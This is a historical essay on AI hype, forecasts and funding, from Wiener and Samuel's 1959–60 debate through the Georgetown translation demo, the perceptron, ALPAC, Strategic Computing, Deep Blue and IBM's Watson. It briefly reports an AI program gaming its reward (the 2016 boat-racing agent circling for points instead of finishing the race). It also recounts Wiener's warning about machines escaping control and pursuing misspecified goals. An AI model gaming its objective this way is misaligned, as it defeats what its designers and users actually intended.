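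Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics, attacked the slogan in a lecture to a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959. In the printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he rejected "in its entirety" the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He thought this belief had led many people to dismiss the dangers of automation.

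Norbert Wiener's main example was IBM's checkers program. He wrote that its tactics could be quite unforeseen and that it could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, so it had escaped from "completely effective control". He granted that people could perhaps understand any machine eventually, but the machine might finish its task long before they did. He compared this to a driver who reacts too slowly to stop the car before it hits a wall.

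Wiener's other examples involved machines that do exactly as they are told. A bottle factory set to maximize production might bankrupt its owner with unsellable stock before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Armed forces would have to use war games to train a machine for nuclear war, since nobody could survive enough real ones. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Wiener wrote that people therefore had to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired.

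Samuel replied in the same journal in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that apart from malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

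Samuel's reply misses Wiener's main point, which doesn't depend on the machine having a will. The bottle factory has no will, but its owner asks for as many bottles as possible, and filling the warehouse is the kind of subsidiary intention Samuel describes. Samuel showed that such aims come from people, but Wiener worried that people would not foresee them or want the results.

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out that has not gone in is true in the sense that the output depends entirely on the program and its data. But his own paper from the year before refutes the idea that the programmer already knew what would come out. Samuel also thought that the choice between believing in magic and accepting that the will is an illusion was more awkward than some of his colleagues found it. Allen Newell and Simon, for instance, told Burck that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer.

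Still, Wiener read too much into the checkers program. It surprised Samuel, but in practical terms he always controlled it. It took about half a minute over a move, and he could stop it or change its settings by hand whenever he liked. A surprising machine is dangerous only if it also acts quickly, controls something important and does things that people can't undo. Wiener understood this, and his warning was about machines that people might soon build. But the checkers program showed originality and no danger, and Samuel was entitled to say so.

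Samuel's reply suited IBM, which was giving its customers much the same message. Wiener also had a stake in the argument, because his reputation rested partly on predictions he had made in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, and his article began by reviewing them. But Samuel's job does not explain his beliefs well. In 1962, while still at IBM, he published an article that would have been unwelcome to anyone selling computers as quick morons. It predicted that machines would "outperform man in most forms of mental activity".

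Samuel also kept his opinion of Wiener after leaving IBM in 1966. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a commentary on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called the fears largely unjustified. In his 1983 lecture he still described computers as "obedient servants". Because he held these views himself, IBM had no need to tell him what to write.

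By 1981 Samuel could point to 20 years in which none of the disasters had happened. Since then, however, designers of learning machines have run into the problem Wiener described, in which a machine pursues the purpose it was given instead of the one its designers intended. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The program had no will of its own and did what its designers had rewarded, which was scoring points.

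### The message in the business press

In October 1961 Science News, a magazine for general readers, ran *Electronic Computers Are Not “Think” Machines*, a title that perhaps alluded to IBM's motto, "Think". Three years later, much of a long article in Fortune repeated the message to the executives that IBM's salesmen called on.

Burck also made the claim in his own words, telling readers that a researcher cannot make a machine do anything "original" until he has "painstakingly instructed it how to be original". This is true on a generous reading, since Samuel had written the rule by which his program improved. But an executive would probably have taken it to mean that the researcher must first have the original idea himself. Burck described Samuel as close to the centre of the field, and discussed Newell, Simon and Marvin Minsky, three of its leading researchers, under the heading "The optimistic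 extremists". IBM was not solely responsible for this view, since specialists such as Hartree had been saying similar things since 1946, independently of its sales force.

Fortune also reported that Samuel thought a machine that copied the brain and acted independently of people was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added a reassuring estimate by others that duplicating the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. By the article's figures, the brain has 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each. The cells would cost $500 million and the connections $10 billion, so the estimate was nearly 100 million times too high. It would be about right only if every cell were connected to every other.

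Samuel himself was optimistic about what computers would do. He told Burck that in 20 years or so businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with other employees. In 1983, when the 20 years were nearly up, he admitted that he had been "completely wrong" about how soon machines would learn and converse.

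## Military money and public promises, 1954–1974

Researchers who relied on defence money had a different kind of customer from IBM's. The American armed forces and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for work years before anyone could use it, so they had to judge proposals largely by what the applicants promised. A researcher who offered a working machine in five years had an advantage over one who offered a better understanding of the problem. If the machine didn't work, the funders would find out only after spending the money.

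### The Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration

Léon Dostert had been General Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and later organized simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. By 1952 he was running an institute at Georgetown University that trained linguists for government service. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert went to the first conference on machine translation that year as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed a practical experiment more than further theory. He took the idea to Thomas Watson Sr. of IBM, a friend since the 1930s.

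On 7 January 1954, at IBM's New York headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 printed each one in English within six or seven seconds. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), reported more than sixty sentences. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules for choosing between meanings, changing word order, and leaving out or inserting words.

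The rules relied on code numbers attached to the dictionary entries. The Russian word *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of". When the program reached *o*, it checked the code on the word before it. *Nauka* ("science") had the code 242, which selected "of", so the program translated *nauka o* as "science of".

Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin had chosen the codes to suit the sentences. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program again chose between the meanings by checking the code on the preceding word. "Vladimir" had the code for "appears", because the only sentence that used the verb with his name said that he appeared late for work. "Law" and "understanding" had the code for "constitutes". The program would have wrongly chosen "appears" in a sentence saying that Vladimir constituted an important factor in political questions. The sentences also contained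 no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

IBM called the result "an unqualified success". Dostert was more careful, saying that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other, and he compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. But he predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" machines might well be translating in important fields of several languages, and he thought about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific writing in general. Plumb (1954) saw "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words or languages in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, which ran on the front page of the New York Times. The press release did include the standard disclaimer that the "brain" could not think independently and only obeyed detailed instructions, which lowered expectations of the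 computer but not of the project.

Government officials were in the audience, and Hutchins thinks attracting research money was probably Dostert's more important aim. The demonstration soon brought in money from the CIA, whose director, Allen Dulles, was another of Dostert's friends. The agency paid for a large translation project at Georgetown through the National Science Foundation. The new team examined the coding from the demonstration for a few months and then abandoned it. Other researchers, who learned of the experiment from the newspapers, thought the publicity premature, though it helped several of them start their own projects in the next two years.

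Hutchins does not consider the demonstration a fraud. The program really ran, and with a bigger dictionary it could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same pattern. But the newspapers preferred to quote the general sentences, which Garvin had fitted most closely to the codes.

### The funders' audit

By 1963 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been paying for machine translation for about a decade, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee, which cost $59,000, counted $19.8 million of government spending on machine translation, two-thirds of it from the Defense Department and the CIA.

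ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine had produced a useful translation of general scientific text without human help, and saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of one. After eight years, the Georgetown project had still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. The report included samples from four systems, one of which, essentially Georgetown's, had translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". In a separate test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension.

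The committee also found that the government didn't need the machines. About 500 translators were registered with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 words for corrected machine translation when outside contractors charged $33.

Garvin and J. C. R. Licklider, who both had particularly good reason to know the field, told ALPAC that they would not advise their companies to offer machine translation as a service. Garvin had moved to the Bunker-Ramo Corporation, which, with its predecessors, had received about $562,000 from the National Science Foundation for translation research. Licklider, then at IBM, had earlier run the Pentagon office that paid for much of America's AI research.

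The committee's members had interests too. Anthony Oettinger was at Harvard, which had received $1.26 million in grants for this research. The committee wanted the government to keep paying for computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language, and Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year, more than the $2 million a year that the agencies had been spending on translation. But these interests hardly explain the committee's verdict on the machines, which rested on tests and prices that others could check.

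Hutchins criticizes ALPAC for judging later systems against the 1954 sentences, which Garvin and Dostert had chosen for a showcase. The criticism is only partly fair, because ALPAC described those sentences as "simple, or selected" text and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". The later systems looked worse partly because they were given a real task.

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, but funding had already begun to fall. According to the committee's own figures, the CIA's grants to Georgetown ran out in 1963, and Air Force spending fell from about $2 million in 1964 to $680,000 in 1965. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, named only Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA among the few American institutions that still had projects.

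ALPAC was right about the immediate prospects, and machine translation took decades longer than Dostert had forecast. Around 1990, researchers at IBM developed a method that ignored grammar and meaning and instead counted which words tended to occur together in large collections of translated text. By 2012, Google and Microsoft were using it for their translation services, according to *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012). Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, have since replaced it. Their predecessors include a machine that the US Navy announced in 1958.

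### The Navy's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron to recognize patterns by learning from examples. The Office of Naval Research paid for it. The Navy demonstrated the perceptron to reporters in Washington on 7 July 1958, before the machine had been built. The Weather Bureau's IBM 704 simulated it, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*. After about fifty trials, the computer could tell punched cards marked on the left from those marked on the right.

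The next day the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The paper added that later perceptrons would recognize people and translate speech instantly. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* quotes a second Times headline from that week, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

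The reporters did not invent all of this. In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced the coming birth of a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The Navy also had reason to want good news, such as a machine that could learn. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, the previous October, and in December television had shown the Navy's own Vanguard rocket exploding on its launch pad. No document here shows that these events influenced the announcement.

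The promise with the shortest timeline came roughly true. The Times had reported that the Navy would build a real perceptron in about a year for about $100,000. Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory's *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (1960), which has a Navy contract number on its title page, appeared 19 months after the demonstration. The machine had 400 light sensors.

A simple perceptron adds up weighted inputs, much as Samuel's checkers program did, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Suppose every sensor on the left has a weight of +1, every sensor on the right has a weight of −1, and the threshold is 0. A card with three marks on the left scores +3 and gets a "yes", and a card with three on the right scores −3 and gets a "no". Telling left from right was therefore about as easy as a perceptron's task could be.

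The perceptron can learn such weights with a rule that raises the weights of the inputs that were on when it wrongly outputs "no" and lowers them when it wrongly outputs "yes". Rosenblatt later proved that this procedure finds weights that work if any exist.

For some tasks they don't. The standard example is "exclusive or", or XOR, where the answer should be "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the two weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*:

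| First input | Second input | Correct answer | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 is not above *t* |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | *a* is above *t* |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | *b* is above *t* |
| 1 | 1 | No | *a* + *b* is not above *t* |

The first row means that *t* is zero or more. The second and third mean that *a* + *b* is more than twice *t*, and so also more than *t*, which contradicts the fourth. No values satisfy all four rows, so no amount of training can help the perceptron. Geometrically, the four cases are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

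A second layer solves the problem. One unit adds the inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is above 0.5, which means at least one input is on. Another outputs 1 only if the sum is above 1.5, which means both are on. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. With one input on it gets 1 − 0 = 1, and with both on it gets 1 − 1 = 0. A person chose the weights in this example, but researchers in the 1960s had no good general method for training the earlier layers of a network.

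Rosenblatt's own machines were more capable than this simple version because they had a layer of fixed, randomly wired units before the weights that learned. With the right units in that layer, a perceptron can compute XOR. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) allowed for such layers in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They proved that for some questions, such as whether a figure is in one piece, the fixed units must take in more of the picture as it grows.

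Minsky and Papert were Rosenblatt's competitors as well as his critics. *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in the computing journal Communications of the ACM, describes how Minsky experimented with neural networks before turning to programs that manipulate symbols, the approach that the leading AI laboratories favoured. He and Papert stood to gain if funding moved away from Rosenblatt's approach, but their theorems are correct regardless of their motives. Their book may not have caused the decline in neural network research on its own. The column cites a citation analysis in which this research was prominent into the early 1960s and much less so in the 1970s and 1980s, so the decline could have begun before the book appeared in 1969.

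Multilayer networks now recognize faces and translate speech, as the Navy predicted, but the claim about consciousness remains unproven. Nothing the 704 did in July 1958 was evidence for any of these abilities.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts

Herbert Simon presented his AI forecasts in November 1957, in a talk to operations researchers, whose profession had grown out of wartime military planning. He and Allen Newell published them in 1958. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his announcement that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics found beautiful, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and become the world's chess champion, unless the rules kept it out. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by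 then take the form of computer programs.

None of this had clearly happened by 1967. The chess forecast came true 30 years late. In 1996, a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for some sixty years. Critics disagree about whether the music forecast has come true. Psychologists adopted computer models as one method among several.

These forecasts were based on the Logic Theorist, a program Newell and Simon had written with the programmer Cliff Shaw. It searched for a proof by trying chains of logical steps and used rules of thumb to drop unpromising ones. According to Communications of the ACM, it did startlingly well on theorems from a textbook, but the same techniques disappointed when their inventors extended them to other kinds of problem. Many early researchers also believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core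 of human intelligence. The computers that eventually became strong at chess used methods that have little in common with human thought, so Simon was wrong about what a victory would show as well as when it would happen.

Money explains these forecasts less well than it explains Dostert's. Newell worked for RAND, which got most of its money from Air Force contracts, and Simon was a consultant there, so both stood to gain from high hopes. But Simon seems to have believed his forecast. It had a deadline, so he risked being proved wrong, and he was still defending it in 1964, with three years left.

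The funders also had more cautious advice. In 1960 Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Two years later he took charge of computing research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and funded AI laboratories generously. He evidently did not need a promise of a thinking machine by 1967 to see some value in their work, which included better ways for people and computers to work together.

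The hype of this period was less uniform than later writers have made it look. Life magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser doubts the quotation because he found so many errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field is better evidence of what researchers expected. Only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50, so the people who made famous predictions were more optimistic than most of their colleagues.

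### The argument from Soviet rivalry

Paul Armer, the head of computing at RAND, gave the armed forces another reason to fund research on intelligent machines. In a paper on attitudes toward such machines, he argued that the Soviet Union put more emphasis on them than the United States did. He called for more American research. Ptak (2011) lists the paper as a RAND document of September 1960 and an article in the trade magazine Datamation in March 1963.

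Armer had met Soviet computer scientists, and their conviction impressed him. But he reported no substantive results from their work, such as a program that did something American programs could not, and some of them had told him that their country lagged in computing. He had evidence of what they hoped to do and believed their government should support, which is a weaker sign of a threat than a working machine would be.

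An appeal to rivalry can win funding without results, because a funder who doubts that intelligent machines are possible may still pay for research rather than risk a rival building them first. Secrecy makes claims about a rival's progress hard to check. In the year Armer wrote, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but the United States turned out to be ahead. Armer's employer stood to gain from the spending he proposed, though he may well have been sincere.

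Publicity in one country can also prompt a rival to start work that the first country then cites. Some of the Soviet enthusiasm for machine translation that worried Americans began with an American publicity event, the Georgetown demonstration. Hutchins traces much of the early Soviet work in the field to it. Dmitri Panov, a Soviet research director, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw the translation program run. His survey of the field that October persuaded the KGB, the Soviet security service, to support research in Moscow. By 1956 Panov's institute had its own small system, with about 1,000 words in each language.

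People later made the same argument about other countries. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing program of the 1980s drew on fear of Japan, and American officials now say similar things about China.

### The cuts of the early 1970s

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later told the historian Daniel Crevier that many of his colleagues had been caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". They had promised ARPA too much in their first proposals and delivered less. They felt unable to promise less the next time, so they promised more. Moravec was recalling other people's motives years afterwards, but his account is plausible, because an honest second proposal would have admitted that the first was wrong, and a competitor might have offered more.

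In 1969 Congress passed an amendment, named after Senate Democratic leader Mike Mansfield, that barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". Lawmakers softened the wording the following year, but ARPA's managers increasingly wanted projects with a military use. The amendment applied to physics and mathematics as much as to AI. Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic science, at a time when the Vietnam War had made military money unpopular on campuses. His reasons did not depend on the failure of AI predictions such as Simon's that a computer would win the chess championship.

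Britain's cuts had more to do with AI itself. The Science Research Council, which paid for most of Britain's academic AI research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he wrote that no part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. If a program has ten options at each step, it faces 1,000 sequences after three steps and 10 billion after ten. Methods that worked on a toy problem could therefore fail on a real one, even with a much faster computer.

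Lighthill supported industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain. He mainly criticized general-purpose robots and the work meant to connect those two fields. Researchers protested that he was an outsider who had misunderstood their field, but being an outsider was also a reason to ask him, since he had no AI laboratory to protect. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government then ended support for AI at all but two universities.

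Historians disagree about how much the broken promises mattered. Communications of the ACM reports that by the early 1970s they had made military and government funders reluctant to continue some of the best-known projects. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey, granted in his history of AI that Mansfield's amendment and Lighthill's report hurt basic research. But he argued that the prospect of useful applications kept overall funding up, and he called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes". Danny Hillis, who later founded a computer company, remembered finding MIT's laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974, the year after Lighthill's report. He recalled that by the time he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had turned out to be no more than simple demonstrations.

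## Expert systems, Deep Blue and Watson, 1980–2022

Around 1980 some American AI researchers began selling programs to businesses, which gave them a source of money besides the Pentagon. Their main product was the expert system, which applied rules that programmers had taken from interviews with specialists. Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, had several hundred rules. *The State of the Art* (Johnson, 1984) gives one as an example. If a patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample comes from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, there is "suggestive evidence" that they are bacteroides. Mycin gave this conclusion a strength of 0.7, where 1 meant certainty. If another rule supported the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4, the program added 40% of the remaining 0.3, for a total of 0.82.

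Mycin had no model of the body behind these rules, and journalists and publicists rarely mentioned how shallow such programs were. They reported that Caduceus, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, contained 80% of the knowledge in internal medicine, but its knowledge did not include the fact that blood flows through arteries and veins. Expert systems also lacked common sense. A program with the rule that birds can fly needs further rules for birds that are newborn, dead or shut in tiny boxes, and nobody can list every exception. An expert system could therefore do very well on the cases its rules covered and fail on a slightly different one. The seller chose which cases to show, as in the translation demonstration of 1954.

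### The sellers at Austin

More than 3,000 people came to the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, up from about 800 in 1980, and two-thirds came from outside the universities. TIMM's sellers advertised their "better brain", and a competitor, Inference Corporation, announced in its brochure that AI had "finally come of age". The scientists' association itself handed out bumper stickers that read "AI: It's for Real". Johnson thought even the salesmen from the more cautious companies, IBM, Xerox and Digital Equipment Corporation, sometimes sounded like carnival barkers.

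An established company had more to lose by boasting than a start-up did. Suppose a boast wins a seller an extra $5 million, but there is an even chance the product will disappoint its buyers. A start-up with no other products keeps the $5 million either way, at least for a while. IBM might have $1 billion a year in other sales to the same customers. If a disappointment costs it 2% of those sales, or $20 million, it loses an average of $10 million to gain $5 million.

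Start-ups also had to attract investors before they had much to sell. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford and his colleagues each put in a few thousand dollars to found Teknowledge, and General Motors later paid $3 million for a little over a tenth of the company. Feigenbaum was open about his own interest when he cited a forecast that AI software would become a $1.5 billion-a-year business, saying that this was "very heartening" to someone who had started one or two of the companies.

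Digital may also have been careful because its staff had seen what expert systems could and could not do. The company used one called R1 to configure customers' computer orders.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the Pentagon's reply

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book that Japan was about to take the lead in AI. Other computer scientists called Feigenbaum "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously. He told a House committee that the era of reasoning machines was inevitable, and suggested that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, the former ARPA), which had long paid for his research, could help meet the challenge.

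DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years, with three military systems as the main goals. The first was a robot reconnaissance vehicle that could travel up to 50 kilometres cross-country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The second was a "pilot's associate" that would take spoken orders and handle routine work in a fighter's cockpit. The third would help the commander of an aircraft carrier group predict what the enemy would do and choose a response. The agency admitted that these goals would severely challenge the technology. The vehicle's vision system alone would need at least 10 billion instructions a second, about 250 times what the most powerful conventional computers could manage. But the agency also wrote that methods for mechanizing "common sense" had "solidified" and were finding wide application. John McCarthy's presidential address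 at Austin the next year made clear that this was untrue.

The program's founders disagreed about what to promise. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund general research and see what uses emerged. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, insisted on particular machines by particular dates, because Congress and the armed services wanted products. In *Computer Intelligence*, a press article from the end of his time there, Cooper promised machines that would "in many ways be able to emulate human beings".

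*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history based partly on interviews with those involved, describes how DARPA officials adapted their case to each audience. Computer scientists heard first about new equipment and research money, then about Japan, and last about weapons. Members of Congress cared most about Japan, the argument that Kahn and Cooper themselves believed least. Evidence of such a gap between what officials argued and what they thought is unusual, though in this case it comes from recollections years later. DARPA had commissioned the history but withdrew its money before the book was finished. According to Roland, the official responsible reasoned that a favourable account would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it.

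Feigenbaum's companies benefited from the program. In 1984 DARPA chose Teknowledge to develop a general-purpose expert system. Lynn Conway, a DARPA manager, then asked for another contractor, and the agency gave about $1.3 million to a struggling company called IntelliCorp. Feigenbaum held a large block of its shares and had advised it to apply. He had believed in expert systems since the 1960s, and none of this shows that he raised the alarm about Japan to get contracts. But he stood to gain if the members of Congress who relied on his estimate of the threat acted on it.

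Roland and Shiman write that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed over fears of nuclear war, increased the program's credibility in the Pentagon by opposing it. The group warned that DARPA was building "killer robots". It also argued that AI was unreliable and full of false promises, but many officers liked the idea of such robots.

Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, made a more damaging criticism that attracted less notice. He wrote in an appendix to a Defense Science Board report that the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative" over what could be done. The program was already under way when the report appeared in December 1984.

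### The warnings of 1984

The Austin meeting ended with a panel on whether the field was heading for a collapse. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired it, described a worst case five years ahead, in which DARPA's vehicles did not move, the Fifth Generation and every start-up failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. Some people were calling this the "AI winter". He did not think it likely, but he wanted his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public.

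Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. He said large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject, and when these groups failed, the companies' presidents would complain to senior officials at the Pentagon. He admitted that he had also overpromised. Ten years earlier, a colleague had told him that his goals were too hard, and he had answered that he could reach them in ten years, but now he said, "I haven't done them."

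Two panellists with a stake in the boom were calmer. Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, expected failures but also enough successes to sustain funding. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had created R1, argued that disappointed customers would simply become better informed. When an audience member asked for successful expert systems besides R1, McDermott named several but conceded he did not know how much their owners used them or what they saved.

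Schank had interests on both sides, which makes his warning harder to dismiss. He had founded AI companies that stood to lose if investors became alarmed, but he also ran a university laboratory and was asking for more people to choose research over product development. A man from a large corporation then said that his group was already "trying to drop the term 'AI'", so at least one buyer was lowering expectations before the collapse.

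### What the programs delivered

DARPA's robot vehicle project showed how promises could distort the work. Clinton Kelly, an official who helped define the project, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and later told the historians that he "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. The Army, the intended customer, saw no need for a robot vehicle and would not help pay for it.

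In May 1985 the vehicle followed a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. The rules let it drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance. The agency had added this test to the schedule, possibly to have something to show during Congress's budget hearings. Martin Marietta, the contractor, passed the tests that followed, and the vehicle eventually reached 20 kilometres an hour. But changes in the light could make it behave differently from one day to the next. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the test road and failed in a parking lot. Time reported that the $900,000 prototype confused shadows with logs. One of the contractor's managers made such faults sound like a stage of growth, telling the magazine that the vehicle sometimes had "a mind of its own", like an infant learning.

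DARPA cancelled the Autonomous Land Vehicle in April 1988. The Pilot's Associate never reached a working cockpit, and in a 1988 demonstration it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. The naval battle management system succeeded. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that it cut some planning tasks at Pearl Harbor from 15 hours to 90 minutes. While the vehicle's developers had to satisfy visitors at demonstrations, the naval system's developers had installed it next to the fleet's headquarters, where officers tried it on real data and told them what to fix.

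The program also met its ambitious goals for speech recognition. Expert systems and computer vision, which had seemed the most promising areas in 1983, were the biggest disappointments. In 2005, robot vehicles completed a long desert course in a race that DARPA itself organized.

Drew McDermott's worst case was fairly accurate. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article, dates the collapse of the market for Lisp machines, computers built especially for AI programs, to 1987. Strategic Computing cancelled new spending on AI the next year. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp did not become large companies despite DARPA's support. Japan's project built working parallel computers but not machines that could converse, and in 1992 the ministry offered its software free to anyone. America's lead over Japan in AI grew during the decade, so Feigenbaum's alarm was mistaken, whatever his reasons for raising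 it. But companies kept using rule-based programs, often under other names, and military logistics planners used one in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Deep Blue, the machine that IBM said did not think

On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won the last game of a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. IBM had spent years on the project and staged the match in a Manhattan skyscraper before a worldwide audience. According to *Thinking Machines*, a history of AI in the magazine *Distillations*, IBM wanted the publicity to sell more computers.

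The press presented the match as a contest between minds. Newsweek's cover line was "The Brain's Last Stand". IBM encouraged the drama but denied that the machine was intelligent. On its website for the match, IBM answered the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence with "the short answer is 'no'". It explained that earlier attempts to copy human thought had not worked well, and that its designers had relied on computing power instead.

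IBM's description was fair. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules its programmers had worked out with the help of grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Unlike Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, it did not learn from its games. Most textbook definitions of AI include search, however, so IBM was using the term narrowly. It was also avoiding a label that the failures of the 1980s had damaged.

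The denial suited what IBM was selling, as its "quick moron" campaign had around 1960. Deep Blue was a version of the RS/6000 SP, a commercial computer with many processors working together, to which IBM had added special chess chips. IBM also promoted RS/6000 SP computers for weather forecasting, drug design and searching through business records. Customers for those jobs wanted speed rather than intuition, and beating a chess champion by calculation was a good advertisement for that speed.

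IBM had another reason to stress calculation. Kasparov thought one of Deep Blue's sacrifices seemed too human for a computer and suspected that a person had intervened. Talk of a creative machine would have fed that suspicion. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained long afterwards that the move was a glitch: the program could not select a best move, so it picked one at random. The incident shows the risk of judging a machine's mind from its behaviour, since one of the world's best players had mistaken a fault for either cheating or ingenuity.

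Nobody can say how much the match contributed to the jump in IBM's share price that writers often credit to it. The American stock market was rising strongly that spring, and IBM's results and plans also affected the price. The same caution applies to the story about Samuel's television demonstration.

### Watson and cancer

In February 2011 another IBM machine, Watson, beat two of the most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. It worked very differently from Deep Blue. For each clue it searched a large store of text, produced a list of possible answers and scored each one by many separate methods. It then combined the scores using weights it had learned from thousands of old clues with known answers. If its confidence in the best answer was too low, it did not press the buzzer.

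IBM now reversed its 1997 position and said that Watson had opened an era of "cognitive computing", in which machines would understand language, learn and reason. In 2014 it committed $1 billion to a new division to sell the technology, and Ginni Rometty, its chief executive, called health care the company's "moonshot". IBM kept one reassurance from earlier campaigns, saying that Watson would assist doctors and not replace them.

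The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston became one of Watson's best-known customers. In October 2013 it and IBM announced that Watson would help in a mission to end cancer, beginning with leukaemia. Three years later the University of Texas System's auditors found that the hospital had spent $62.1 million on the project, including $39.2 million paid to IBM, without using the system with patients. The hospital had meanwhile switched to a new electronic records system, and the Watson system did not work with it. The auditors mainly faulted the hospital's purchasing and stated that they were not judging the technology, so their report doesn't establish how much Watson contributed to the project's failure.

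Internal IBM presentations provided stronger evidence about the technology. In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported that these presentations, from 2017, described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations by a related product, Watson for Oncology. In one case, it suggested giving a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding a drug that can make bleeding worse. The patient was invented for testing, and STAT found no report of harm to a real patient. According to the presentations, the problem was the system's training. Doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it on at most a few hundred invented cases for each type of cancer, so it learned those doctors' preferences more than what had helped patients.

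Some published results were better. At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, Watson's advice matched that of the hospital's specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But agreement doesn't show that the patients did better, and a system that only repeats specialists' recommendations adds little where specialists are available.

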